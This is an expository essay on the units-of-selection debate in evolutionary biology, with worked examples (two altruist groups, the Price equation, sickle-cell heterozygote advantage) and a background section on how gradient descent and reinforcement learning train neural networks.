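# Units of selection and levels of optimisation in evolution and machine learning

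## Selection, levels and training: the background

Natural selection changes a population when some members leave more offspring than others and the offspring resemble their parents. In the textbook case the members are organisms. Faster deer escape predators more often and leave more fawns, so the herd becomes faster over the generations. But organisms consist of cells, cells contain genes, and many organisms live in groups, and the entities at each of these levels also multiply and die out at different rates. The problem of the units of selection is which of these entities selection acts on in a given case. Biologists have argued about particular cases since Darwin, and philosophers of biology also dispute whether such cases always have a right answer. Realists hold that there is a fact about the level or levels at which selection acts, while conventionalists hold that in some or all cases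 there are only more and less useful descriptions of the same events. A similar puzzle has come up about artificial neural networks, whose behaviour results from a long series of small corrections, because it is not obvious what, if anything, those corrections select.

### Lewontin's three conditions

The modern form of the problem owes much to *The Units of Selection*, a review article in which the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Individuals in a population vary in their form, physiology or behaviour. Variants differ in fitness, meaning their rates of survival and reproduction. Fitness is heritable, meaning that parents' and offspring's contributions to future generations are correlated. The population will evolve while all three conditions hold. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps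 the most commonly cited summary of the theory. In his 1985 version, quoted in the chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Lewontin required the trait to be heritable instead of fitness. The later wording is easier to use when following a single trait through a population.

The three conditions are broad. Inheritance may run through genes, the cell's cytoplasm or culture. Resources need not be scarce, since two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use will still undergo selection if one divides faster. Most importantly, the "individuals" need not be organisms. Lewontin describes experiments by Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues in which bare RNA molecules evolved in a test tube that held a copying enzyme and the chemical building blocks of RNA. When the experimenters added a substance that interferes with copying, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant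 mutant took 2.0. Without the substance, both doubled every minute. The conditions also apply to whole populations. If "population" replaces "individual" throughout, they describe how one population comes to make up a larger share of its species.

Because these entities are nested, selection can act at several levels at once, and selection at one level can oppose selection at another. Lewontin's best example is a gene variant in house mice, the *t* allele. A male with one copy of *t* and one normal copy would ordinarily pass each to half of his sperm, but about 85% of his effective sperm carry *t*. This gives *t* a large advantage among chromosomes, but it is at a large disadvantage among organisms because males with two copies are completely sterile. Mice also live in very small breeding groups that one or two males dominate, so a group occasionally has only sterile males and dies out, along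 with its copies of *t*. Lewontin attributes the genetic make-up of the species to the "more or less equal interaction" of selection at all three levels.

Lewontin's other case is myxoma, a virus introduced to Australia to control rabbits. At first it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Researchers later infected laboratory rabbits with virus from the wild and found that it had become milder. He argued that mildness gives a virus no advantage over other viruses in the same rabbit. But mosquitoes carry the virus from rabbit to rabbit, and they do not bite dead rabbits. Each rabbit holds a population of viruses, and the populations that kill their host soonest are the first to go extinct.

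Because the same pattern appears in such different materials, theorists use neutral names for the two levels in any comparison. A particle is the smaller entity, and a collective is the larger entity it belongs to. The terms are relative, so a mouse is a particle in its breeding group and also a collective of cells.

Lewontin thought some levels matter more than others. The speed of evolution at any level depends on how much the entities there differ in fitness, how faithfully they pass on those differences, and how fast they turn over. Populations usually pass on their differences poorly, because migration and mutation change their composition, whereas a chromosome or a bacterium copies itself almost exactly. Populations also turn over slowly, typically outliving many generations of their members. He therefore expected selection among populations to be weak except where colonies are small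 and short-lived, as with the mice and the viruses. He also remarked that there was much theory about selection above and below the organism but almost no direct evidence for it.

### Altruism and the argument over groups

Most of the argument about levels has been about altruism, a term that in biology has nothing to do with motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* defines an organism's behaviour as altruistic when it increases the expected number of offspring of other organisms and reduces the organism's own. A vervet monkey that gives an alarm call helps others escape but draws the predator's attention to itself. Sterile workers in an ant colony are the extreme case, since they leave no offspring. If selection only ever favours some organisms over others, such behaviour ought to disappear, because a monkey that keeps quiet benefits from the others' calls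 without the risk of calling.

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin suggested that self-sacrifice could evolve because a tribe with many members ready to sacrifice themselves would defeat other tribes, even though the brave left fewer children than their comrades. By the middle of the twentieth century, many ecologists and students of animal behaviour assumed that evolution works for the good of the group or the species. The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards turned this assumption into an explicit theory in 1962. He argued that animals limit their own numbers so that the population does not exhaust its food, and that selection among populations produced this restraint. George C. Williams attacked the theory in 1966. As Lewontin relates it, Williams argued that ordinary selection on individuals explains many of the supposed group adaptations, that selection through relatives explains others,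 and that the self-regulation of numbers on which the theory chiefly rested does not occur. John Maynard Smith raised another difficulty, which Richard Dawkins later named "subversion from within". A selfish mutant in a group of altruists will outbreed them, usually long before the group has had time to outcompete another group. W. D. Hamilton had shown in 1964 that a gene for altruism can spread if its bearers help relatives, who are likely to carry the same gene. This became the theory of kin selection, and for some twenty-five years most biologists thought it made group selection unnecessary. In the 1990s, the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson revived group selection as multilevel selection, with models in which altruism evolves because groups differ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these models are mathematically equivalent to kin selection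 in most if not all cases, though some biologists dispute this, and opinion remains divided over what the equivalence means.

### Replicators and interactors

Some of that quarrel came from people using one phrase for several things. In the 1970s Dawkins distinguished replicators, the things that get copied, from vehicles, the bodies that carry them. The philosopher David Hull revised this distinction in 1980. He defined a replicator as "an entity that passes on its structure directly in replication", and an interactor as an entity that interacts with its environment as a whole, so that its success or failure determines which replicators get copied and how often. In the deer example, the deer are the interactors and the genes that make some of them fast are the replicators. A deer is not a replicator because it does not copy itself as a whole.

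"What is the unit of selection?" may be a question about what is copied or about what succeeds and fails. Some philosophers proposed keeping "unit" for replicators and "level" for interactors, but usage never settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) distinguishes two more questions. One is who benefits from the process in the long run (for Dawkins, the surviving genes). The other is which entity ends up with adaptations, in the sense of traits that look designed for its good. The answers to these questions can differ in a single case. Groups may differ in output because of their composition, and so count as interactors, without any group acquiring an organ or a habit that exists for the group's sake.

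Wynne-Edwards had made both claims together, and his critics attacked them together. In 1987 Maynard Smith conceded that there had been "semantic confusion" about group selection, for which he might be partly responsible (the passage is reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*). He had taken the phrase to imply groups isolated enough from one another to produce new groups like themselves, while Wilson had meant only that selection acts on groups. Clearing this up removes some of the disagreement, but people who agree that the question is about interactors can still disagree about which entities are interactors.

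### Two groups of ten

An invented population of twenty organisms, split into two groups of ten, shows why. Group A has eight altruists and two selfish members, and group B has two altruists and eight selfish members. Each organism has 10 offspring, plus 10 times the share of altruists in its group, minus 2 if it is an altruist itself. The organisms reproduce asexually, and offspring are always the same type as their parent. The twenty organisms together make up the metapopulation.

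| | Group A | Group B | Metapopulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists at the start | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Offspring of each altruist | 16 | 10 | 14.8 on average |
| Offspring of each selfish member | 18 | 12 | 13.2 on average |
| Total offspring | 164 | 116 | 280 |
| Altruists among the offspring | 128 (78.0%) | 20 (17.2%) | 148 (52.9%) |

The behaviour is altruistic by the biologists' definition. Each altruist gives every member of its group, itself included, one extra offspring, but the behaviour also reduces its own offspring by two, a net loss of one. If an altruist in group A became selfish, it would have 17 offspring instead of 16, and its nine companions would each have one fewer.

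The altruists' share falls within both group A and group B but rises across the two groups combined, because group A, where most of the altruists are, contributes more of the next generation. This gain would not last forever if the groups stayed apart. Under the same rules, the altruists' overall share would reach 55.7% in a second generation, but their share within each group would keep falling, eventually to zero. In Sober and Wilson's models, the groups therefore break up from time to time, their members mix, and new groups form that again differ in their proportion of altruists.

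Sober and Wilson would explain the rise from 50% to 52.9% at the level of groups. In *Unto Others* (1998) they used a table with the same structure, with two groups of a hundred, one with 20% altruists and the other with 80%, and an overall rise from 50% to 51.6%. They described selection between groups as a force that favours altruism and selection within groups as an opposing force that favours selfishness. In *The Evolution of Altruism*, Gildenhuys (2003) objects that every step of their calculation uses the fitness of altruists and selfish organisms in one group or the other, and none uses a value for the fitness of a group. He adds that the groups produce individuals but no offspring groups. The later literature calls this kind of group success MLS1, to distinguish it from MLS2, in which groups give rise to groups.

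Gildenhuys argues that a gene for altruism has different effects in different surroundings, and that altruists do well when most of the organisms around them are also altruists. The numbers above are consistent with this. The average altruist lives in a group that is 68% altruist, and the average selfish organism in one that is 32% altruist. This difference gives altruists 3.6 more offspring, but their altruism reduces their own offspring by 2, so they average 1.6 more than selfish organisms (14.8 against 13.2). One can therefore calculate the whole outcome from facts about individuals and the other members of their groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point more generally: altruism can evolve only if those who receive help are more likely than average to be altruists themselves. If a single gene causes the behaviour, one can also describe the outcome without mentioning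 organisms, as a rise in the gene's frequency from 50% to 52.9%.

Everyone in the dispute accepts the table, and more counting will not settle their disagreement. Someone who prefers the group account can reply that who an individual interacts with is a fact about its group, and that the individual account has only moved the group into the description of the environment.

### The Price equation

The usual tool for discussing such cases is an equation that George Price worked out around 1970. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it using only algebra. Each type *i* of ancestor makes up a share qᵢ of the ancestral population, has the value zᵢ for some trait, and has fitness wᵢ. The average trait value is Z, and the average fitness is W.

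Two further definitions are less intuitive. The quantity q′ᵢ is the share of the descendants that *come from* ancestors of type *i*, whatever those descendants are like, so that q′ᵢ = qᵢwᵢ/W. And z′ᵢ is the average trait among those descendants. The change in the average trait is then

```
ΔZ = Σ q′ᵢ z′ᵢ − Σ qᵢ zᵢ
   = Σ q′ᵢ (z′ᵢ − zᵢ) + Σ q′ᵢ zᵢ − Σ qᵢ zᵢ
   = Σ (q′ᵢ − qᵢ) zᵢ + Σ q′ᵢ (z′ᵢ − zᵢ)
```

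The second line only adds and subtracts Σ q′ᵢzᵢ. In the last line, the first sum is the change that comes from some types leaving more descendants than others, which Frank identifies with selection. The second sum is the change that comes from descendants differing from their ancestors, through mutation or anything else that happens in transmission. Putting qᵢwᵢ/W in place of q′ᵢ and multiplying by W gives the form in which most people meet the equation:

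```
W ΔZ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)
```

Here Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait, which measures how much the two vary together across the population. E is the average over all the ancestors, and Δz is the difference between an ancestor's trait and the average trait of its descendants.

In the two-group example, let z be 1 for an altruist and 0 for a selfish organism. Average fitness is 280/20 = 14. The covariance is the average of w times z, which is 148/20 = 7.4, minus the product of the two averages, 14 × 0.5 = 7. Dividing the resulting 0.4 by 14 gives 0.0286, the rise in the altruists' share from 50% to 52.9%. The transmission term is zero because offspring always match their parents. If one in ten of the altruists' offspring were selfish, the covariance would not change, so selection would still favour altruists, but the transmission term would subtract 5.3 percentage points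 and their share would fall from 50% to 47.6%.

The equation is an identity. It holds for any two sets whose members one can match up as ancestors and descendants, so no observation could contradict it. Critics such as the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak have called it a tautology that gives people the illusion of having built a model. Frank replies that he called it a tautology himself, and that much useful mathematics consists of restating a quantity in an equivalent form. Both are right that it is a tautology, and this matters for the levels question because the figure of 0.4, a covariance over all twenty organisms, is the same whichever account of its causes is correct. Price also found a way to divide the covariance between levels, but the result is another identity, and someone still has to argue that its parts correspond to causes.

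Price wrote that his mathematics "applies not only to genetical selection but to selection in general". Frank's version requires only a rule that links the members of one set to the members of another, and the two sets need not be ancestors and descendants in the ordinary sense.

### How training changes a neural network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called parameters. A large language model has billions of them. The network takes in numbers, which may encode a picture, a sentence or a position in a game, and uses its parameters to compute other numbers from them. The parameters usually start at random values, which produce useless output, and training is the procedure that changes them.

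Training requires a way to score the network's outputs. In the simplest case, the trainers have examples with known right answers, and the score is a number called the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from those answers, so lower is better. In the first phase of its training, a language model processes huge amounts of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. The loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the one that follows.

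Training uses gradient descent to reduce the loss. For each parameter, the computer calculates a slope, which is how fast the loss would change if only that parameter changed slightly. Together, these slopes make up the gradient. The computer then adjusts each parameter by a small amount, proportional to its slope, in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this with a new batch of examples, often many thousands of times.

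A network with two parameters is enough to show how gradient descent works. Suppose the network multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, and the loss is the square of the error. With *a* = 2, *b* = 1, an input of 1 and a right answer of 6, the output is 2 and the loss is 16. The slope of the loss is 2 × (2 − 6) × *b* = −8 for *a* and 2 × (2 − 6) × *a* = −16 for *b*. Subtracting one hundredth of its slope from each parameter changes *a* to 2.08 and *b* to 1.16, which raises the output to about 2.41 and lowers the loss to about 12.9. The size of each parameter's correction depended on the value of the other. In a real network, it can depend on a very large number of other parameters, so it is hard to describe what happens to one parameter without describing the others.

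Reinforcement learning covers the many tasks that have no right answer to compare with, only a way of telling better results from worse. The system acts, and a program or a human judge assigns the result a number called the reward, such as 1 for a won game or a rating of how helpful an answer was. The network's policy is the mapping it computes from situations to actions. In a common family of methods, the computer samples several outputs from the current policy, compares each reward with the average, and adjusts the parameters along a gradient to make the better outputs more probable and the worse ones less probable. The reward is part of the training program, and it affects the network by setting the direction and size of these adjustments.

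A single reward often arrives at the end of a long series of actions. A model may write a thousand words and receive one score for all of them, even if only one sentence made the answer good or bad. Credit assignment is the rule that determines which parts of the output or of the system change after a score, and by how much. The crudest rule makes every word of a well-scored answer more likely, including words that contributed nothing.

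Trained networks also have layers of organisation, though these are less tidy than genes, cells and organisms. A single parameter seldom does anything recognisable on its own. Researchers have found circuits, which are parts of a network that together perform an identifiable piece of its computation, such as detecting that a phrase occurred earlier in the text. All the parameters together determine the policy. A language model's policy can produce text in the voice of many characters, or personas, including the assistant that users talk to.

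## The realist view: the level of selection is a fact

Realists about levels start from a distinction that applies to any kind of selection, between properties that cause an entity to do well and properties that merely accompany those causes. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Sober illustrated this with his son's toy, a closed cylinder containing balls of different sizes and a stack of discs with holes that get smaller from the top disc to the bottom one. When the child shakes the cylinder, each ball falls until it reaches a disc whose holes are too small for it, so the smallest balls end up at the bottom. Balls of the same size also have the same colour, and the smallest are black, so shaking also sends the black balls to the bottom.

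Sober would say that there is selection *of* small balls and *of* black balls, but selection *for* smallness only, because a small green ball would fall to the bottom if added and a large black ball would stay near the top. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, defines both terms for living things. There is selection *of* a trait when individuals with the trait have a higher average fitness than individuals without it, whatever the reason. There is selection *for* a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better.

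The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that evolutionary theory could use this distinction. In *What Darwin Got Wrong*, he and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini considered hearts, which pump blood and make a thumping noise. If every organism that does one also does the other, selection cannot increase one without increasing the other. The claim that there was selection for pumping alone is then a claim about what would have happened if some organisms had had one trait without the other. They argued that only a mind that chooses between traits, or a law about which traits selection favours, could make such a claim true. Selection has no mind, and they held that there are no such laws.

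Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replies that Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini already accept the premises his argument needs. They agree that a person who gets tipsy on whisky with ice can find out which ingredient is responsible by trying each without the other. Since "selection for" describes a causal relation, the same method applies. A biologist could ask how well organisms would do if their hearts pumped silently, or thumped without pumping. When two genes always occur together in the wild, biologists can disable each one separately and then both in a laboratory. Sober also thinks that biology has general truths of the kind Fodor denied. Under certain conditions, including random mating and equal costs of rearing sons and daughters, a surplus of males creates selection for producing daughters.

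This reply seems right that there is a fact, though not every such fact is easy to discover. Experiments on living organisms give only indirect evidence of what caused a trait to spread in their ancestors. But if there are facts about which of two traits causes an organism's success, there may also be facts about whether the properties of genes, organisms or groups cause a success. Entities at all three levels can do well together, just as small balls and black balls reach the bottom together.

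### Correct books and missing causes

Sober and Lewontin applied this idea to genes in *Artifact, Cause and Genic Selection* (1982). Williams and Dawkins had argued that the gene is the unit of selection, partly on the grounds that evolution can always be described as a change in gene frequencies and a fitness calculated for each gene. Sober and Lewontin accepted that these calculations give the right frequencies, but denied that selection therefore acts at the level of the gene, because one can calculate a gene's average fitness even when combinations of genes are what cause survival.

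Their main example was heterozygote superiority, in which organisms with two different versions of a gene do better than organisms with two copies of either version. The standard case is the sickle-cell gene, which has an ordinary version, A, and a sickle version, S. People inherit two copies of the gene. Where malaria is common, people with two A copies (AA) are more likely to die of it, people with two S copies (SS) suffer from severe anaemia, and people with one of each (AS) have some protection from malaria and usually escape the anaemia. Suppose the chances of surviving to adulthood, relative to AS, are 0.9 for AA, 1 for AS and 0.2 for SS.

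To find the fitness of a gene, one averages over the bodies in which its copies occur. Let *q* be the frequency of S. If mating is random, a copy of S has another S beside it with probability *q* and an A beside it with probability 1 − *q*. The same holds for a copy of A, so

```
fitness of S = (1 − q) × 1   + q × 0.2 = 1 − 0.8q
fitness of A = (1 − q) × 0.9 + q × 1   = 0.9 + 0.1q
```

When S is rare, at 1%, its fitness is 0.992 and A's is 0.901, so S spreads. At 50%, its fitness is 0.6 and A's is 0.95, so S declines. The two are equal at *q* = 1/9, where both are about 0.911, and there the frequency of S settles. A population of 8,100 newborns at this point looks like this:

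| | AA | AS | SS | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborns | 6,400 | 1,600 | 100 | 8,100 |
| Chance of survival | 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.911 on average |
| Survivors | 5,760 | 1,600 | 20 | 7,380 |
| Copies of S among survivors | 0 | 1,600 | 40 | 1,640 |

Of the survivors' 14,760 copies of the gene, 1,640 are S, which is exactly one ninth. A and S have the same average fitness, so those averages alone show no selection, even though 640 AA newborns and 80 SS newborns die while every AS newborn survives. Random mating then restores the original proportions of the three combinations, and the same pattern of deaths follows in the next generation. This selection keeps the frequency of S constant, because the advantage of AS over AA balances the heavy losses among SS. The average fitnesses of A and S give the right frequency but leave out the selection that maintains it.

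The fitness of S also changes from 0.992 to 0.6 as S becomes more common, although the effect of each combination on survival stays the same. Next to an A, an S raises the chance of survival from 0.9 to 1. Next to another S, it lowers the chance from 1 to 0.2. In *The Nature of Selection*, Sober required that a positive cause of survival raise the chance of survival in at least one background and lower it in none. Neither S nor A meets this requirement, but having one copy of each does.

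Many people would find this requirement too strict, since many traits that biologists regard as causes of success help in some environments and harm in others. Defenders of genic selection reply that the partner gene is part of a gene's environment. This reply has some force, but accepting it means giving up the single average fitness per gene that the simple version of the genic account relied on. Sober and Lewontin's argument seems strong against that version.

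### Lewontin's later argument

Lewontin returned to the subject a quarter of a century later in *The Generational Cycle of State Spaces and Adequate Genetical Representation* (Lloyd, Lewontin and Feldman, 2008), which focuses less on causes and more on what a model has to contain. The values 0.9, 1 and 0.2 in the calculation above are survival rates of pairs of genes, so one cannot obtain them by studying A and S separately. The genic model uses information from a description of genotypes (the combinations of genes that organisms carry) but reports results in terms of single genes.

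For this reason, Lloyd and colleagues reject the common view that two models are equivalent if they predict the same changes in gene frequency. They also ask whether a model is dynamically sufficient, meaning that its variables are enough to calculate the next generation. Under random mating, gene frequencies are sufficient as long as the fitnesses of the genotypes are already given. They are not sufficient when organisms fertilise themselves. Suppose a population starts with 25% AA, 50% AS and 25% SS, and all three genotypes survive equally well. Self-fertilisation halves the share of AS in every generation, to 25% and then to 12.5%, but the frequency of S remains 50%, so gene frequencies alone don't show the change.

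The gap matters more when genotypes differ in survival, because populations with the same gene frequencies can then evolve differently. Suppose S has a frequency of 1/9 in two populations with the survival rates from the table. One population mates at random, so S has a fitness of 0.911 and stays at that frequency. The other has self-fertilised for so long that no AS individuals remain. Every S there is paired with another S and has a fitness of 0.2, so S will soon be rare.

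Lloyd and colleagues add cases in which even the survival rates of genotypes are not enough. If the number of offspring depends on which two types mate, the relevant fitness belongs to the pair. They cite Walter Bodmer's 1965 demonstration that, in general, no equation in gene frequencies can represent this kind of selection. They also don't treat the genotype as the one correct level. Their complete account moves through six descriptions, including those of bodies, mating pairs, and sperm and eggs. A biologist may write the change from one generation to the next in any of them, if the values from the whole cycle are available. This claim is weaker than Lewontin and Sober's in 1982. It shows that the choice of description is more constrained than it looks, but a conventionalist could accept it, because it leaves open whether one of the adequate descriptions identifies the causes correctly.

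### Differences between and within

To extend the argument from genes and organisms to groups, realists need to say what selection at each level consists of. Sober and Wilson, and multilevel theorists after them, define the levels by where differences in fitness occur. Group selection requires differences between groups, individual selection requires differences between individuals in the same group, and genic selection requires differences between genes in the same organism.

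These definitions separate two genes that look alike when one counts only frequencies. The *t* allele in house mice is under genic selection, because it gets into most of a male's effective sperm at the expense of the normal copy. The sickle-cell gene is not under genic selection, because an AS parent passes on A and S equally often. There is no difference in fitness inside the organism, so the whole effect comes from differences between people.

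By the same definitions, individual selection favours selfishness and group selection favours altruism in the two groups of ten. The altruists' share falls within each group but rises overall. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend found in every part of a population reverses when the parts are combined. Sober (2024), in *Units of Selection*, treats this paradox as the key to understanding how selection can make altruism more common.

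Other writers use "individual selection" to mean the overall difference in fitness between two types of individual, whichever groups they live in. Altruists in the example have more offspring on average, so in this sense individual selection favours altruism. Sober and Wilson call this conclusion the averaging fallacy. As Clarke explains in *Adaptation, multilevel selection and organismality*, they find the overall figure uninformative because a trait can spread through selection only if its bearers are fitter on average. The figure therefore restates the result and leaves out the reason for it, which is that altruists do well when they live in groups with enough other altruists. Sober and Lewontin made the same objection to the average fitness of a gene.

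Anyone may define "individual selection" as they like, but the realist's claim is about the processes the term refers to. For example, whether groups differ depends partly on how animals form new groups, which a field biologist can investigate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all models of group selection before 1978 assumed that migrants from every group mix in one pool before settling. If colonists travel together from a single parent group, the new groups differ much more, and group selection can be effective under a far wider range of conditions.

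### When a difference between groups is a side effect

A difference in fitness between groups is still not enough for group selection, as Williams argued in 1966. Suppose one herd of deer consists of fast runners and another of slow ones. Predators catch fewer of the fast deer, so their herd grows while the other shrinks. The herds differ in fitness only because fast deer survive better than slow deer. Williams called the first a herd of fast deer and saw no need for the further idea of a fast herd.

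Samir Okasha, in *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006), calls such a link between a group's trait and its success a cross-level by-product. The herd's speed is correlated with its success just as the balls' colour is correlated with their position in the toy. We can test for a by-product by imagining that an individual changes groups. If a slow deer moves to the fast herd and predators catch it as often as before, the herd made no difference to it. If an altruist from the group with two altruists changes places with a selfish member of the group with eight, it has about seven more offspring than before because its new companions help it more, so the group's composition does affect its members' success.

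The answer would change if the deer affected each other. If fast deer spotted predators early and their flight alerted the rest, a slow deer would be safer in the fast herd, and some of the herd's success would come from its composition. But each herd's average speed and survival could be the same with or without these effects, so we cannot tell from the averages alone whether there is group selection, and have to find out how the deer affect each other.

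Selection at a higher level can also produce by-products at a lower one. When S is rare, its copies do better on average than copies of A (0.992 against 0.901). On the realist view, this difference between genes is a side effect of differences in survival between organisms with different combinations of A and S. Okasha's term captures how a correlation at one level can come from selection above or below it. The multilevel definitions therefore need to say that differences at a level have effects at that level.

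### Tests for a real level

Philosophers have tried to turn this idea into a general test. Their tests address only which entities are interactors, which is one of the questions that "unit of selection" can refer to.

William Wimsatt and Elisabeth Lloyd proposed versions of a test based on additivity. If the effects of the parts add up, we don't need to treat the whole as a unit. In the sickle-cell example, additive effects would put the survival of AS halfway between 0.9 and 0.2, at 0.55. It is actually 1, so a sum over single genes does not capture the effect of the combination, and the organism counts as an interactor.

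The test works less well for the two groups of ten. A group with no altruists has 100 offspring, and each altruist adds exactly 8, which gives 116 for two altruists and 164 for eight. If one applies the test to the groups' total output, the effects are additive and the groups do not count as a level of selection. Yet an altruist has 16 offspring in the group with eight altruists and 10 in the group with two, and this dependence on the group is what Sober and Wilson mean by group selection. Non-additivity therefore seems to be evidence of one way a whole can matter, and not a condition that every real level has to meet.

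Robert Brandon used a different idea, screening off. One factor screens off another from an outcome if knowing the second doesn't help us predict the outcome once we know the first, while knowing the first still helps once we know the second. Suppose a deer without the genes for speed runs fast because it has eaten well, and escapes as often as a deer that has the genes. Then the deer's speed screens off its genes from its survival, and selection acts on the organism. In Williams's herds, a deer's own speed also screens off the speed of its herd, so the herd's success is a by-product by Brandon's test, as it is for Okasha.

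For the altruists the result is again less clear. The number of altruists fixes a group's total output, but so does a list of how many offspring each member has. Each makes the other redundant, so neither screens the other off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no technique for identifying interactors has won general acceptance. That is awkward for realists, but it does not refute them. Doctors could disagree about the best test for a disease without doubting that some patients have it. It would be more worrying if tests for interactors disagreed even when all the causes were known, as they nearly are for the two groups of ten.

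Denis Walsh, Tim Lewens and André Ariew argued in 2002 that natural selection is a statistical pattern in a population rather than a cause, so the problem of levels disappears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that they still want to sort a population into classes that predict and explain how it changes. They therefore have to decide whether those classes are types of gene, organism or group, and a poor choice will give a poor model even if selection is not a cause.

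### Several true explanations

Realists do not have to claim that each evolutionary change has only one correct explanation. Sober gives an example with no levels in it. Suppose organisms interact in pairs, and an altruist gives its partner *b* extra offspring at a cost of *c* to itself. An altruist gains *b* if its partner is also an altruist, and so does a selfish organism. If everyone would otherwise have *x* offspring, the averages are

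```
altruist: x − c + b × Pr(partner altruist | altruist)
selfish:  x     + b × Pr(partner altruist | selfish)
```

Here Pr(partner altruist | selfish) is the probability that a selfish organism has an altruistic partner. Subtracting the second line from the first shows that altruists have the higher fitness exactly when

```
Pr(partner altruist | altruist) − Pr(partner altruist | selfish) > c/b
```

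Under this condition altruism will probably increase, though chance may prevent it in a finite population. If pairs form at random in a large population, the left side is zero and altruism declines. The same rule applies to the two groups of ten, with an organism's own group in place of its partner. The left side is then 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, which exceeds the cost divided by the benefit, 2/10.

The inequality contains no term for kin, groups or genes. The condition is the same whether altruists meet because they are siblings, settle in the same places or recognise each other. Sober calls this kind of law a consequence law, which states what follows from given differences in fitness, and distinguishes it from a source law, which states what produces those differences. He compares this with classical physics, where gravity and electricity are different forces but change an object's motion according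 to the same law. A consequence law can explain why altruism spread, and a source law adds detail about the causes.

We can also describe the pairs by levels. In a mixed pair, the selfish partner has *b* + *c* more offspring than the altruist, so selection within pairs favours selfishness. A pair of altruists has 2(*b* − *c*) more offspring than a selfish pair, so selection between pairs favours altruism whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. This account and the inequality are both true. A realist can accept both but denies that a correct calculation in terms of individuals or genes shows that nothing about the pairs made a difference. A conventionalist may accept every fact about who meets whom and how they affect each other, and still deny that there is a further fact about whether the pair is a level of selection.

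## The conventionalist view: one set of causes, several correct divisions

Conventionalists can accept everything realists have found out about which mice are sterile, which newborns die of malaria and how much altruists help their companions, but they deny that these facts always settle which entity selection acts on. Someone who knows all the causes in a case still has to draw a line between the entity under selection and its surroundings, and conventionalists think there is often more than one correct place to draw it.

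Most conventionalists call themselves pluralists, but so do some realists. The philosopher Robert Wilson (2003), in *Pluralism, Entwinement, and the Levels of Selection*, separates "unit pluralism", the view that selection really acts on entities of several kinds, from "model pluralism", the view that different models can be correct accounts of one process. Conventionalism belongs with model pluralism. Sober and David Sloan Wilson defended both kinds. They argued that groups and individuals are real levels, but also described selfish gene theory and some other supposed rivals of group selection as different ways of looking at the same world. So even leading realists allow some choice of description, and the dispute is about how much.

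### Dawkins's claim about genes

The main argument of *The Selfish Gene* (1976) is factual, although readers often associate Dawkins with conventionalism. Copies of a gene can persist for a very long time, but sexual reproduction breaks up an organism's combination of genes after one generation, and groups merge, split and exchange members. Dawkins concluded that only genes last long enough, and are copied accurately enough, for selection to accumulate changes in them. This could turn out to be false, for example if some groups passed on their make-up more faithfully than chromosomes do.

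The argument is also about replicators. Lloyd (2005), in *Why the Gene Will Not Return*, points out that Dawkins used "unit of selection" to mean a replicator and classed groups as vehicles, so by his definition groups could not be units. The argument therefore leaves open which entities are interactors.

Dawkins came closer to conventionalism in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982). He compared the gene's and the organism's points of view to the two ways of seeing a Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube in which either of two faces can appear to be at the front. Neither way of seeing it is a mistake, and the lines stay the same. He still thought the gene's point of view covered more cases, including those in which a parasite's genes alter its host's body or behaviour.

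### Dividing up a gene's surroundings

The philosophers Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher turned this suggestion into an explicit position in *The Return of the Gene* (1988). They argued that there are often several equally adequate ways to represent a selection process, and that for every such process at least one of the most adequate representations treats properties of genes as the causes. Their position therefore guarantees an account in terms of genes, but not one in terms of organisms or groups. They also concluded that realists were looking for "targets of selection" that do not exist.

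They had to answer Sober and Lewontin's objection that a gene's average fitness hides the causes of survival. Sterelny and Kitcher replied that the trouble comes from averaging too soon. In the sickle-cell case, every copy of the gene has a partner, and that partner is part of its surroundings. One can therefore sort all the copies into those that sit beside an S and those that sit beside an A, and compare the two alleles (versions of the gene) separately in each of these allelic environments. The 8,100 newborns described earlier, whose population had reached the frequency at which S settles, carry 16,200 copies:

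| | Beside an S | Beside an A | All copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of A at birth | 1,600 | 12,800 | 14,400 |
| Copies of A that survive | 1,600 (100%) | 11,520 (90%) | 13,120 (91.1%) |
| Copies of S at birth | 200 | 1,600 | 1,800 |
| Copies of S that survive | 40 (20%) | 1,600 (100%) | 1,640 (91.1%) |

Beside an S, copies of A survive more often than copies of S (1 against 0.2), but beside an A they survive less often (0.9 against 1). The last column contains only the equal averages that Sober and Lewontin found uninformative. The two middle columns show the deaths that those averages concealed, with selection for A in one environment balancing selection for S in the other. Within each environment, having one allele instead of the other always has the same effect, which meets Sober's requirement that a cause must not help in some backgrounds and harm in others.

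Biologists already treat organisms this way. A dark moth may escape birds more often than a pale one on sooty tree trunks but less often on clean ones. Biologists say that colour has different effects in different environments, not that it has no effect on survival or that the real unit of selection is a moth paired with a trunk. A realist who objects to the same treatment of genes needs to explain why a tree can be part of a moth's environment but one allele cannot be part of another's. Replying that the other allele is inside the organism assumes that the organism's skin is the right place to draw the line, which the conventionalist questions.

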